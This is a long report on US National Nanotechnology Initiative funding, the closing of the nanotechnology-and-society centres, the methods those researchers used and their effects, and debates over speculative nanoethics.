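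The National Science and Technology Council reports $53.9 million for Responsible Development in 2024 and an estimated $49.1 million for 2025. The category includes toxicology, so these totals alone don't show how much went to social research. Of the 2024 money, $10.5 million came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and $4.3 million from the Environmental Protection Agency, which mostly study exposure and hazards. The NSF, historically social scientists' main source of money, put in $13.5 million for everything the category covers. In 2012 it reported $36.8 million for education and societal dimensions and another $24.2 million for environmental, health and safety research.

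A fairer comparison combines the categories. In 2012, the two categories covering education, social research and safety together received $151.8 million. In 2024, the two covering roughly the same ground received $80.5 million. After adjusting for a rise of about 37 per cent in consumer prices, that was a fall of around 60 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the NNI as a whole. Social research was therefore part of a group of activities that shrank much faster than the overall programme, and toxicology shrank with it.

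### Nanotechnology kept its money

Agencies reported $1.91 billion in nanotechnology funding for 2010 and $2.25 billion for 2024, an increase of about 18 per cent. Funders did not give up on the field, so the loss of its social research needs another explanation.

After adjusting for inflation, however, spending fell by about 18 per cent between 2010 and 2024. US consumer prices rose by about 44 per cent over that period, which makes the 2010 total worth about $2.75 billion in 2024 money. The true fall may be a little larger, because NASA's recent figures include work by its science directorate that earlier reports left out. NASA reported $19.7 million in 2010 and $80.1 million in 2024.

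Still, the programme lost purchasing power gradually and remained very large. President Biden's request for 2025, over $2.2 billion, was the largest in the NNI's history, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024). Total funding since 2001, including the 2026 request, comes to nearly $47 billion.

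For 2026, the Trump administration asked for $1.45 billion for nanotechnology, 32 per cent less than the estimate for 2025. It asked for $15.5 million for Responsible Development, a cut of 68 per cent. The NSF's contribution to that category would fall from $13.5 million to $3.2 million, and the contributions of the occupational safety institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would end. The Department of War's nanotechnology spending, however, would rise by about 9 per cent.

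These are proposals, and Congress does not vote on a total for the NNI. It funds the agencies, which then work out how much of their spending counts as nanotechnology. The proposed cut also has little to do with anyone's opinion of nanotechnology's social effects, since the NSF's whole contribution to the NNI would fall by about two-thirds, and physicists and chemists would lose funding too. The centres had closed ten years before the 2026 request, so it was not the reason they closed.

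### When the excitement faded

Forecasts, budget requests and votes in Congress show roughly when the hype occurred. Sargent cites two market forecasts from 2007 and 2008. The consulting firm Cientifica expected products using nanotechnology to bring in $2.95 trillion a year by 2015, half of it from semiconductors, and its competitor Lux Research expected $3.1 trillion. Roco and two colleagues put the actual figure for 2008 at $200 billion. Lux's optimism was already defensive in tone, since it titled its announcement "Overhyped Technology Starts to Reach Potential".

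Businesses were still increasing their share of research spending, which suggests that investors' confidence had not collapsed. Lux estimated that companies provided $9.6 billion of the $17.8 billion spent on nanotechnology worldwide in 2010, more than half for the first time.

Politicians' enthusiasm seems to have weakened soon afterwards. The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 to renew and amend the 2003 Act, and passed nearly the same bill again in February 2009, but the Senate acted on neither. In 2010 supporters attached the bill to a larger science bill, but Congress removed it before passing the rest. Nobody introduced a comprehensive renewal in Congress from the start of 2011 to December 2013.

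President Obama's budget requests also fell, from $2.13 billion for 2012 to $1.77 billion for 2013 and $1.70 billion for 2014. Actual spending had peaked in 2010. General austerity explains part of the decline, and much of the fall in the 2014 request came from the Department of Defense, where several projects had finished. But the decline and the failed bills together suggest that nanotechnology stopped being a political priority sometime between 2010 and 2012.

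### Which explanations fit the dates?

Lower expectations could explain the decline, although the NSF's spending held steady while politicians were losing interest. The agency reported $34.5 million for education and societal dimensions in 2010, $33.4 million in 2011 and $36.8 million in 2012. Five-year grants may account for some of the delay, since an agency that has promised a university money until 2015 will usually keep paying, even if it would not make the same promise again. Lower expectations may therefore not have affected spending until the awards ended.

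The best explanation for when the two centres closed is the length of their grants. The NSF funded them through its Nanoscale Science and Engineering Centers programme. It had established 19 such centres, most of which were laboratories, and by 2013 only 11 still received money. Chemists and engineers were losing centres on much the same schedule, so the social scientists were not singled out.

No equivalent national centre for nanotechnology and society followed the two that closed in 2016, although some of their people found support for related work under the name of responsible innovation. By 2013, however, the NSF had opened three Nanosystems Engineering Research Centers. These were a newer kind of centre, meant to develop whole devices and systems. The 2014 plan also promised work on environmental and health effects at three dedicated centres and in more than 60 smaller groups.

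Social scientists often complain that toxicology took their money. The table makes this look plausible, since spending on environmental, health and safety research more than doubled between 2007 and 2012, while spending on education and societal dimensions rose by only 7 per cent, less than inflation. The NSF also proposed a transfer of this kind in its 2012 budget request. It planned to move funds from several categories into safety research, raising it to $34.5 million, and to reduce education and societal dimensions to $29.0 million.

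But the transfer did not happen. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's figures for actual spending in 2012, the NSF spent $24.2 million on safety research and $36.8 million on education and societal dimensions, almost the reverse of its plan. Most of the growth in toxicology funding came from other agencies. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reported $7.3 million for 2010 and $13.6 million for 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security went from nothing to $8.9 million. Toxicology received most of the new money for studying nanotechnology's effects, but there is little sign that this reduced social scientists' existing funding.

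Toxicology was also easier for these agencies to justify. A regulator that must decide whether a sunscreen or a workplace is safe needs measurements and can defend their cost as part of its ordinary duties. No agency had a comparable legal duty that depended on a sociologist's findings. This probably explains why safety research had ten funders while social research relied so heavily on one. Toxicology funding was still not secure in the long run, as the figures for 2024 and the request for 2026 show.

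The turn towards commercial products helps explain the change in budget categories more than any cut in spending. In 2010 the White House and the agencies launched "signature initiatives" in solar energy, manufacturing and electronics, and in 2012 they added sensors and data systems. Spending on the initiatives rose from $246 million in 2011 to $294 million in 2012. Officials then gave the initiatives their own budget category in the same reorganisation that removed "Education and Societal Dimensions", and cited the growing emphasis on applications as a reason for the reorganisation. Applications, devices and systems later grew from under 24 per cent of NNI spending in 2016 to over 38 per cent in 2024.

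With commercialisation, the people running the programme became more interested in whether American companies could manufacture things. Commercialisation could instead have increased demand for social research, since products on sale raise more immediate questions about labelling, liability and jobs than materials in a laboratory do. The latest outside review of the NNI, published by the National Academies in 2025, covered research facilities and their users. All six of its main recommendations were about infrastructure, and one was that Congress should rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

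There is one clear case of a newer technology drawing social research away from nanotechnology. From 2007 to 2010, the Department of Energy's Office of Science supported some work on nanotechnology's social and environmental effects. In the 2012 supplement, officials reported that the office would not continue this work because its research on ethical, legal and social questions was moving to bioenergy and synthetic biology. The department had contributed only $0.5 million a year to the societal category, so the direct loss was trivial. But the decision shows that an agency can stay committed to studying social effects and still stop studying those of a particular technology.

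The NSF may have reasoned the same way when the two centres' awards ended. The dates fit that explanation, but the budget documents give no reason for the decision, so we cannot tell from them whether the NSF had lost interest in nanotechnology or felt that ten years of study was enough. The most defensible explanation is that the centres closed because their fixed terms ended, and were hard to replace because they depended on a single agency. By then, the novelty of nanotechnology was also no longer a strong argument for another ten years.

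### What a reserved share would have changed

The genome programme is a useful comparison because the law reserved at least 5 per cent of its funding for social research, a minimum that the House Science Committee had declined to copy for the NNI.

Five per cent of the NNI budget would have been about $71 million in 2007, $93 million in 2012 and $112 million in 2024. "Education and Societal Dimensions" never received 5 per cent, even in 2010 and even counting its spending on teaching. Education, social research and safety research, including toxicology, together received 8.2 per cent in 2012, but the comparable figure for 2024 was 3.6 per cent. A fixed 5 per cent share would therefore have provided more money in 2024 even if safety research had counted towards it.

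The genome programme also outlasted the Human Genome Project, which had created it. The project finished in 2003, but research on its ethical, legal and social implications continued, and Dolan and colleagues looked back on three decades of it in 2022. A nanotechnology centre had to persuade the NSF to fund it again every five years. Researchers on genetics and society also had to compete for individual grants, but they did not have to argue each time that the subject deserved funding.

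The rule would have been harder to apply to nanotechnology. The genome project's money went mainly through two agencies, each of which set aside its own percentage. The NNI's total is the sum of what 15 or more agencies, including the armed forces, decide to spend. Congress would have had to make each agency fund social research, which some had no staff to manage, or make the NSF pay 5 per cent of the whole total. In 2012 the second option would have taken $93 million of the NSF's $466 million for nanotechnology, and its scientists would surely have objected. Agencies could also have met the target by classifying more of their teaching as social research, which the existing category allowed.

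Reserving a percentage of the budget does not protect researchers when the whole budget falls. For 2026 the White House proposed deep cuts across the NIH and a merger of most of its institutes, which put the genome programme at risk along with the science it studies. But a reserved share does prevent a disproportionate cut. Even 5 per cent of the NNI's reduced 2026 request would be $72 million, nearly five times what the administration requested for Responsible Development.

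## What did the researchers do, and did it change anything?

Social scientists who studied nanotechnology organised public forums, placed colleagues in laboratories, ran surveys and wrote histories. Their best-documented effects were small changes in how individual laboratories worked. They also trained students and built a network of scholars. There is little evidence that they changed the direction of nanotechnology as a whole or the rules that govern it.

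### Anticipatory governance

David Guston, a political scientist, directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. The centre was guided by anticipatory governance, which means considering several possible futures, involving the public, and working with scientists while research is still under way. Its supporters wanted scientists, officials and citizens to practise thinking about consequences while a technology was still easy to change. They did not claim to predict which future would arrive, but critics doubted that the approach could avoid speculation.

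The centre put this idea into practice through real-time technology assessment, which Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed in 2002. An assessor who waits for a finished product can recommend regulating it or banning it, but has little chance to influence its design. Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessors to work alongside the scientists and report back to them as the research went on. The centre's third annual report, published by CSPO, the university's science-policy consortium, divides the work into four parts:

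- **Research and innovation systems.** Analysts searched databases of papers and patents to find out who was working on what, and where.
- **Public opinion and values.** Pollsters questioned the public and leading nanoscientists.
- **Deliberation and participation.** Staff wrote scenarios and asked members of the public to discuss them.
- **Reflexivity.** Social scientists worked with laboratory researchers and studied whether this made them more aware of the choices they were making.

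CNS-ASU also tried to use several of these methods on one subject, nanotechnology and the brain. In its fourth annual report, the centre described this "end-to-end" assessment as nearly complete. Staff had written short fictional scenes about the technologies, and scientists had checked the scenes for technical plausibility. One scene described a brain implant that loads information into its user's head overnight. In another, a company sequences the DNA in sewage to track down individuals.

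### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The centre held its largest public exercise in March 2008. It was about human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to extend people's physical and mental abilities. The organisers adapted a Danish method, the consensus conference, in which a small panel of ordinary citizens studies a technology, questions experts and agrees on recommendations.

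*National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the procedure. Teams at six universities, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California, advertised for volunteers and chose panels that roughly matched the population. Panellists filled in a questionnaire and read a 61-page briefing, which included the fictional scenes. They spent a weekend talking with their local group, then joined the other groups for nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question specialists in law, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields. On a second weekend, each group wrote a report that all its members could accept. The panellists then answered the questionnaire again. Seventy-four people finished, and each received $500.

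All six groups worried about whether regulation would work and wanted the public to have better information. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access to any enhancements. Only three raised possible harm to the environment, which received most of the money agencies were spending to study nanotechnology's effects.

Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, analysed the questionnaires in more detail. The table combines figures from Cobb and from Hamlett and colleagues.

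| Panellists' view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of enhancement exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Oppose implants that send information from brain to brain | 30% | 51% |
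| Oppose bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 14% | 36% |
| Support implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |

The main change was that panellists formed opinions. More than half had no view of the balance of risks and benefits at the start, and almost everyone had one by the end. Hamlett and colleagues report that the share who were at least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. Because so many panellists began without an opinion, the 82 per cent is weak evidence of real enthusiasm, and the fall does not necessarily mean that discussion turned people against the technology. The answers about particular devices are easier to interpret. Panellists continued to support an implant that would catch disease early, but turned against devices that would give healthy people new powers.

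Cobb found no consistent sign that discussion pushed groups further towards whatever most of their members already thought, as critics of such exercises warn it can. Panellists' average score on six factual questions rose from about 4.0 to 5.3, but their scores did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. Cobb had no comparison group, so some of the effect may have come from reading the briefing. People who read it at home might have changed their minds just as much, at far lower cost.

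The forum had even less effect on policy than on opinion. In Denmark, a parliamentary board takes the citizens' recommendations to parliament. The American organisers promised only to distribute the reports widely, and in March 2009 several scholars briefed the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that recruiters had told applicants the process was meant to produce recommendations for policy makers, although it had no formal link to them.

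*Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) found that most panellists regarded the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much wider effect. Many also found the online sessions chaotic and complained that some of their main questions went unanswered. Although the forum was an exercise in democratic participation, panellists in Cobb's data came away feeling more competent to take part in politics but slightly less confident that taking part would make any difference.

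### Inside the laboratory

Erik Fisher, also at Arizona State, tried to influence research more directly. He used a method this report calls socio-technical integration, in which a social scientist or humanist joins a laboratory and discusses social considerations with researchers as they make decisions. He had developed it over 33 months with engineers at the University of Colorado at Boulder. *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, calls the method "midstream" because it comes after funders have chosen a project but before there is a product to regulate.

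Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, sets out the four parts of the conversation, which the visitor repeats as the work proceeds:

1. **Opportunity.** What problem or choice has come up?
2. **Considerations.** What goals, limits and concerns bear on it?
3. **Alternatives.** What else could the researcher do?
4. **Outcome.** What did the researcher decide?

In one case at Boulder, an engineer thought it was worth trying to grow carbon nanotubes inside a fibre, without knowing whether the result would be useful. Growing nanotubes requires a catalyst, and at first the engineer could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound that was messy to work with. A second option came up in conversation, ferrofluid, which is a liquid containing magnetic particles. The ferrocene experiment failed, but the ferrofluid worked, and a 2007 doctoral dissertation reported nanotubes grown with it inside quartz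 tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres. The engineer also changed a waste disposal method, modified the equipment and wrote safety rules.

Fisher had not told the engineer what to do. The experiment aimed only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently, according to the summary in *Nanotechnology and society*. Congress had asked for something close to this in 2003, when it wanted social research to influence the direction of laboratory work. But of the three researchers Fisher worked closely with at Boulder, only one changed any practices.

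The NSF then paid for a larger test. Doctoral students each worked in two laboratories, ideally for 12 weeks in each, and used Fisher's questions to structure their conversations. Fisher's final report to the agency, reproduced by Grantome, covers 30 studies in 13 countries, across nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other fields. In 93 per cent of the studies, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently. In 83 per cent they discussed values more fully, and in 66 per cent they changed a procedure or a direction of research.

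The visitors recorded changes in practice in all 11 studies where they used the questions often, in most of the 11 where they used them less often, and in none of the 8 where they did not use them to structure conversations. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the visitors chose how closely to follow it and also reported the results. A laboratory that welcomed its visitor was probably more likely both to sit through repeated questioning and to act on it.

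In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe some of the changes. Several members of one laboratory started wearing their lab coats again after a visitor's talk about ethics and safety. In another laboratory, a researcher wanted to know whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet part of the cycle had found none, but a conversation with the visitor raised the idea of testing the dry part, where the researcher found them. Eighteen months after one study ended, the laboratory's director said that some changes had lasted and others had not. The changes that lasted fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research.

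These are real changes, and some made people safer, but they also suited the laboratories. An engineer has every reason to accept a cleaner catalyst that works better. We can learn much less from these examples about what would happen if a social scientist suggested stopping a profitable or prestigious line of research.

### Workshops, surveys and histories

Dutch researchers worked with a wider circle of people, using a method called constructive technology assessment. It aims to bring more people and more concerns into the design of a technology, so that society does not have to deal with the effects afterwards. Arie Rip, Thomas Misa and Johan Schot had described the method before the NNI existed, in *Managing Technology in Society* (1995). Rip's group at the University of Twente applied it within NanoNed, the Dutch national nanotechnology programme.

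An assessor first studied one area, such as food packaging, and interviewed the people working in it. The assessor then wrote several scenarios showing how the choices of laboratories, companies, regulators and consumers might affect one another. For instance, packaging companies might wait for clear rules before investing, while regulators waited for products before writing rules. Next, the assessor invited people from these groups to a workshop to discuss the scenarios and question one another's assumptions. They could then adjust their own plans.

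This approach has an advantage over a citizens' panel because some of the participants can change the product. It also makes the assessor's influence hard to measure, because a company that changes its plans after a workshop may have been about to do so anyway. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, found that European scholars saw Arizona's real-time technology assessment as an adaptation of this earlier work to American conditions, and valued it mainly as proof that the approach could work on a large scale.

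Surveys were the most common method. *How social science should complement scientific discovery* (Berube, 2018) reports that early surveys found the public knew very little about nanotechnology. Later surveys found that attitudes to it correlated with ideology, religion and cultural outlook.

In an experiment published in 2009, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and several colleagues tested how cultural outlook affects views of nanotechnology. Some people read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits, and others read nothing about them. People with different outlooks had similar views if they had not read the account. Among those who had, people who valued individual initiative and established authority tended to see more benefit, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility tended to see more risk. This was evidence against the expectation, held by some members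 of Congress, that information alone would produce public acceptance. The citizens' forum could not test the finding well because only 9 per cent of its panellists were Republicans.

The centre at UC Santa Barbara, under the anthropologist Barbara Herr Harthorn, specialised in how people perceive risk. In 2009 Terre Satterfield, Harthorn and colleagues combined 22 earlier surveys. They found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk than benefit by about three to one, but that about 44 per cent were unsure. Harthorn also worked with Nick Pidgeon of Cardiff University on matching public workshops in California and Wales. Participants in both places were more positive about using nanotechnology for energy than for health and human enhancement. Public reactions therefore depended heavily on the application, which a single question about "nanotechnology"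 could easily miss.

Santa Barbara also employed historians, among them Patrick McCray, whose account of the NNI's origins shows how its promoters won support. Such historical work does not guide a laboratory's next steps, but it remains useful whether or not the promised technology arrives, which is less clearly true of opinion polls about hypothetical products.

The pollsters found no sign of the public revolt that Congress had feared, but they could not show that social research had prevented one. Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology, and Berube notes that they worried less about particular applications of it than about many other risks.

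### What papers and citations can show

Youtie and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure the Arizona centre's influence. They searched two large indexes and found 1,760 relevant social science and humanities papers on nanotechnology published between 1990 and March 2013. The centre was responsible for over 10 per cent of these papers and 14 per cent of the citations.

The centre's members were also well connected. Among the 467 authors with at least two papers, its senior members averaged 7.3 links to co-authors, compared with 2.0 for authors outside the centre. They were much more likely to connect authors who had not worked together. The centre's co-authors came from 29 US states and 22 countries. Natural scientists also cited the centre's articles, with physical and biological science papers accounting for 35 per cent of the citations.

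The citation advantage may be smaller than it looks. Youtie and colleagues did not exclude self-citations. They also attribute 292 publications to the centre at one point. If all 292 belong to the set of 1,760, the centre's share is nearly 17 per cent, and its papers received slightly fewer citations than average.

The evaluators were also not independent. Fisher was one of the four authors, another had a post at the same Arizona consortium, and the centre's NSF grant paid for the study. They acknowledged that they could not establish that the centre had caused the network to form, and that most researchers in the field remained outside any connected group. A large, well-funded centre would probably have many co-authors whatever the quality of its ideas.

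The more serious problem is that a citation shows only that one author mentioned another. A chemist may cite a survey of public attitudes in the first paragraph of a paper even if the survey had no effect on the experiment. Another may change an experiment because of social research and not mention it in the paper.

Youtie and colleagues looked for this second kind of influence by surveying all 798 people in the centre's database, which included anyone who had attended even one event, and 440 replied. The researchers also used interviews with 80 people who had been involved for more than a year. Most respondents said the centre's concepts had influenced them more than its skills or methods had. Some environmental scientists said they had focused a nanoparticle paper on products that children were likely to eat, because they wanted the results to matter to the public. That paper did not cite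 the centre. But one of the scientists, talking about this interest in society, began by saying "I don't know if it's CNS", so even in this example the centre's influence is uncertain.

### Why some placements failed

Ana Viseu's experience was very different from the cases Fisher collected. For about three years from 2004, Viseu was the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, a shared laboratory where visiting researchers make very small devices. *Caring for nanotechnology?* (Viseu, 2015) concludes that such placements are "designed to fail" because the host wants a social scientist who will look after nanotechnology without disturbing it.

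Viseu asked a colleague to teach her to use the equipment, and they spent three nights in the cleanroom. She hoped this would lead to collaboration. The director was delighted and planned to list it in the annual review as public outreach. She also sent students two readings on the social side of laboratory work, but the director objected that they were too theoretical. When the staff were planning safety videos, she suggested asking the facility's users what they found difficult. After an uncomfortable silence, the manager proposed consulting only users who were "accommodating". Later, after she gave a talk that drew on her observations, the director said at a staff meeting that people should be careful what they said in front of her.

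The managers did want an online database of publications on social and ethical issues. Viseu thought it duplicated better work elsewhere, but they insisted. They could count its entries, and it was always the main item on social and ethical issues in their annual reports to the NSF.

Viseu blamed the arrangement more than the individuals. She was the only social scientist in a facility with about 30 full-time staff, she had no permanent post, and the people she was studying paid her salary. The director estimated that 95 per cent of the budget went on buying and running equipment. In that position she could contribute very little beyond what her colleagues already wanted.

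This is one person's account of one workplace, and the director might remember it differently. But Viseu heard similar stories from many others, mostly women, and notes that social scientists seldom publish their failures. If she is right, published studies make placements look more successful than they are. She also cites the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who tried to work as an equal partner in an American synthetic biology centre and was dismissed.

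Fisher's defenders can reply that Viseu's experience counts against only one way of organising a placement. Fisher's students came for short stays supported by a separate project, and they asked about decisions the researchers were already making. Viseu was an employee with a vague job description, in a facility that mainly provided services to other scientists. Her proposals also assume that placements can work. She wanted teams of social scientists instead of individuals, funding the host does not control, freedom to set their own tasks, and evaluation by other social scientists.

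These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but Viseu's main objection still applies. Fisher's students left every decision to the laboratory, and most of the changes they reported were ones its members were happy to make. Viseu's idea for the safety videos was also modest, but it would have given other people a say in how the facility worked, and her colleagues rejected it.

### The case for and against the field

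After about 25 years in the field, Berube wrote that social scientists had sometimes succeeded but "more often failed to accomplish very much at all". He argued that scientists often added them to large grants for show and scheduled their talks at the end of conferences, when most of the audience had gone home. He also blamed his fellow social scientists for lecturing scientists about ethics and for collecting the opinions of people who knew almost nothing about the subject and told pollsters what they seemed to want to hear.

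Berube had little to gain by saying this about his own career, which makes the judgement more credible. Still, it rests on experience rather than a count of projects, and it partly reflects a preference for experiments over surveys and interviews. Like Viseu, Berube thought the work could succeed under better conditions. He mainly wanted social scientists to have an equal part in running projects, and he advised colleagues to refuse grants that did not offer them respect and influence.

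The best reply to Berube is the evidence from the laboratories. In the ferrofluid case, we can identify a specific decision, including the option the engineer first considered and the one that replaced it, and a dissertation describes the result. Few attempts to influence research from outside have such detailed evidence of their effect. The centres also received too little of the NNI's money to be reasonably blamed for failing to redirect the whole programme.

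Training is another fairly strong case. The Arizona centre ran an annual winter school, and its students and affiliates made up 16 per cent of the 467 authors whom Youtie and colleagues mapped. Fisher and Guston report that the laboratory project had produced more than 30 publications by the start of 2012, and that a Dutch genomics centre had hired one of its doctoral students, Daan Schuurbiers, to find out whether private laboratories wanted similar help. Some of these people later used the methods in work on responsible innovation. Training is easier to document than a change in policy, but its value depends on what the trainees go on to do.

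There is much less evidence that the field influenced regulators. The citizens' forum led to a briefing for members of Congress, but neither Youtie and colleagues nor Berube trace a particular regulation to the field's work. The closest case began in an environmental engineering laboratory, where a visiting student, Bastien Miorin, asked a researcher about throwing nanomaterials out with the ordinary rubbish. The researcher called the conversation "a waste of time", but soon stopped the practice and held a meeting about whether the material was hazardous waste. Nobody at the meeting could settle the question. It needed an answer from a regulator, which a student on a short visit could not provide.

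## Was it a mistake to study futures that did not arrive?

Studying a future that never arrived was a mistake when scholars treated that future as a forecast or neglected more pressing questions to study it. Some scholars of nanotechnology did both, as several critics pointed out from 2007 onward. But the critics tended to overstate how common this was, since much of the funded research was about public opinion, laboratory practice and materials that already existed.

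The critics objected to speculative ethics, moral analysis that treats an unproven future technology as if it were already coming. Berube complained that social scientists had achieved little, whereas these critics thought many ethicists had chosen the wrong subject.

### From "if" to "then"

The best-known statement of the objection is *If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann. It criticizes writers who begin a sentence with something that might happen and end it with a consequence that needs attention at once, as if the possibility were inevitable. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

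One of his examples concerns molecular manufacturing, and he attributes it to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years.
2. Goods would then be abundant all over the world, and economies would need a new organisation.
3. So we need to prepare for global abundance.

Step 2 may be true, but it depends on the supposition in step 1. Step 3 is unconditional, so the writer has to show that molecular manufacturing is likely enough to justify doing something about it. Nordmann thinks people skip this argument because they confuse what the laws of nature allow with what humans can build. Drexler's calculations were mainly evidence that the laws of nature allow molecular manufacturing.

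The argument has other gaps. A working nanofactory might not bring abundance, because patent holders could keep prices high and land would still be scarce. It might also be better to wait to see what the machines could produce before redesigning an economy around them. Suppose the argument depends on four things: the machines are possible, someone builds them within 50 years, they lead to abundance, and preparing early helps. If each has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 1 in 16. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly confidence should fall when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps.

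Nordmann compares this with the warning that if global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded with questions about the present, such as whether the trend was real and what could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of living under water.

Nordmann is right about the logic, and would be right even if someone built an assembler tomorrow. But he has shown only that the argument is incomplete. Its supporters can still complete it by giving evidence that the technology is likely, or by showing that the stakes are so high that a small chance is enough.

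Nordmann was less convincing about which futures to dismiss. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rested on a big assumption that might prove false. Nordmann used this as an example of asking people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Human-level AI by 2050 no longer seems incredible, so Nordmann's disbelief was not a very reliable guide either.

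### The cost of attention

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on remote possibilities while real developments go unexamined. He developed this argument with Arie Rip, whose group ran the Dutch scenario workshops, in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer had complained in 2003 that ethics was lagging behind the science. Six years later, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip wrote that the old gap had closed, but that a new one had opened because most of the ethicists had got too far ahead of the science.

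They gave two examples. Ethicists were discussing what would happen to privacy once machines could read thoughts, although nobody knew enough about the brain to predict how an implant would perform in it. Few nanoethicists had looked at deep brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease and which can change a patient's mood and even personality. The second example was about diagnosis and monitoring. Ethicists worried about tests that would reveal diseases no one could treat, but extra data do not improve a diagnosis until researchers have linked them causally to a disease. Remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, got relatively little attention.

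Nordmann and Rip attributed this partly to a new demand for the ethics of nanotechnology, which scholars had met with too much speculation. The technology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical study, and philosophers who discussed its power made that power more credible. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to examine the quality of the promises and hold people to account for them. They also wanted more work on particular technologies, since antibacterial surfaces raise different questions from smaller computer chips.

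The argument that speculation took attention from more immediate problems depends on how much attention it took and where that attention would otherwise have gone. The argument is strongest where both topics need much the same skills, as when a philosopher spends a month on mind-reading that could have gone to deep brain stimulation. Speculation probably did less to hold back research on nanoparticles, because few philosophers could have done the toxicology and US spending on safety research was rising fast anyway. Nordmann and Rip also counted publications without saying how many were about remote futures. Their claim about "most nanoethics" is an informed judgement and may be right, but the count does not establish it.

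### Did nanotechnology need its own ethics?

In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007), Adam Keiper doubted that there was enough for a new field to study. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, people had been practising medicine for thousands of years, and ethicists could apply old methods to old problems. Nanoethicists were working on a science that had hardly started, and many of the machines they discussed might prove impossible.

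Keiper thought the field had trouble with facts, politics and values. Its writers slid from current research to the wildest forecasts, even though an imagined technology may be impossible, a possible one may never exist, and one that does exist may differ from what anyone expected. Their political proposals were often impractical, such as arms control for weapons that nobody had made. On values, Keiper complained that scholars either polled the public or adopted a fashionable goal such as sustainable development, and seldom asked what was worth protecting.

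Keiper also found little new. The "digital divide" of the 1990s, the fear that computers would leave the poor behind, had come back as the "nano-divide". Even John Weckert, who edited the new journal *NanoEthics*, admitted in its first issue that the problems might not be new in any interesting sense. Cyrus Mody and two fellow historians answered Keiper in a long letter, which one of them posted as *Need for Nanoethics??* (2007). They began by agreeing that he had corrected some sloppy or hasty thinking.

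Keiper makes a good case against a separate discipline, but one of his own examples shows that a problem can be worth studying without having its own discipline. Samsung sold a washing machine that released 100 quadrillion silver ions in each cycle. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung claimed that the ions killed bacteria. Samsung could escape regulation by dropping the claim from its advertisements, without changing the machine. A lawyer could have studied that loophole in 2007 without forecasting anything.

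Keiper accepted that safety research was timely, so his criticism that the field began too early applies only to its other work. He contrasted nanoethics with bioethics, which he said was "if anything, late in coming". But lateness is a doubtful merit, because a field that starts late cannot help people who have already been harmed. The genome programme suggests that it is better to start early but study existing institutions, such as insurers and employers.

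Keiper also reports figures that weaken the argument about cost. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which worried about the effects of molecular manufacturing, had two people, and a similar organisation, the Nanoethics Group, had three. Molecular manufacturing was prominent in the debate over speculative ethics, but very few people worked on it full time.

### When a small chance is enough

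The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to the critics in 2008, calling the issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the problem is current or remote. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

Suppose an ethicist can work on either a harm that is certain to affect 1,000 people or one that has a 1 per cent chance of affecting a million. The expected number of victims is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If the work is equally likely to help in both cases, the ethicist has more reason to work on the unlikely harm.

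But early work on a remote danger is usually less likely to help, because a rule for an imaginary technology can't be tested like a rule for an existing one, and may be designed for the wrong machine. Peterson's safety rules, for example, were for self-replicating assemblers, and would have been largely irrelevant to the fixed factory that Drexler described in 1992. If early work on the remote danger is 100 times less likely to help, its expected benefit in this example drops to a tenth of that of work on the certain harm.

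Roache is right that ethicists should not ignore a future merely because it is improbable. But her argument does not justify any particular project until someone has estimated how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much can usefully be done in advance. By these criteria, the case for studying Nordmann's example, global abundance, is weak, because abundance is not a catastrophe and governments could probably adjust as cheap goods appeared. The case for studying the deliberate misuse of replicators is stronger, because there might be no time to respond afterwards.

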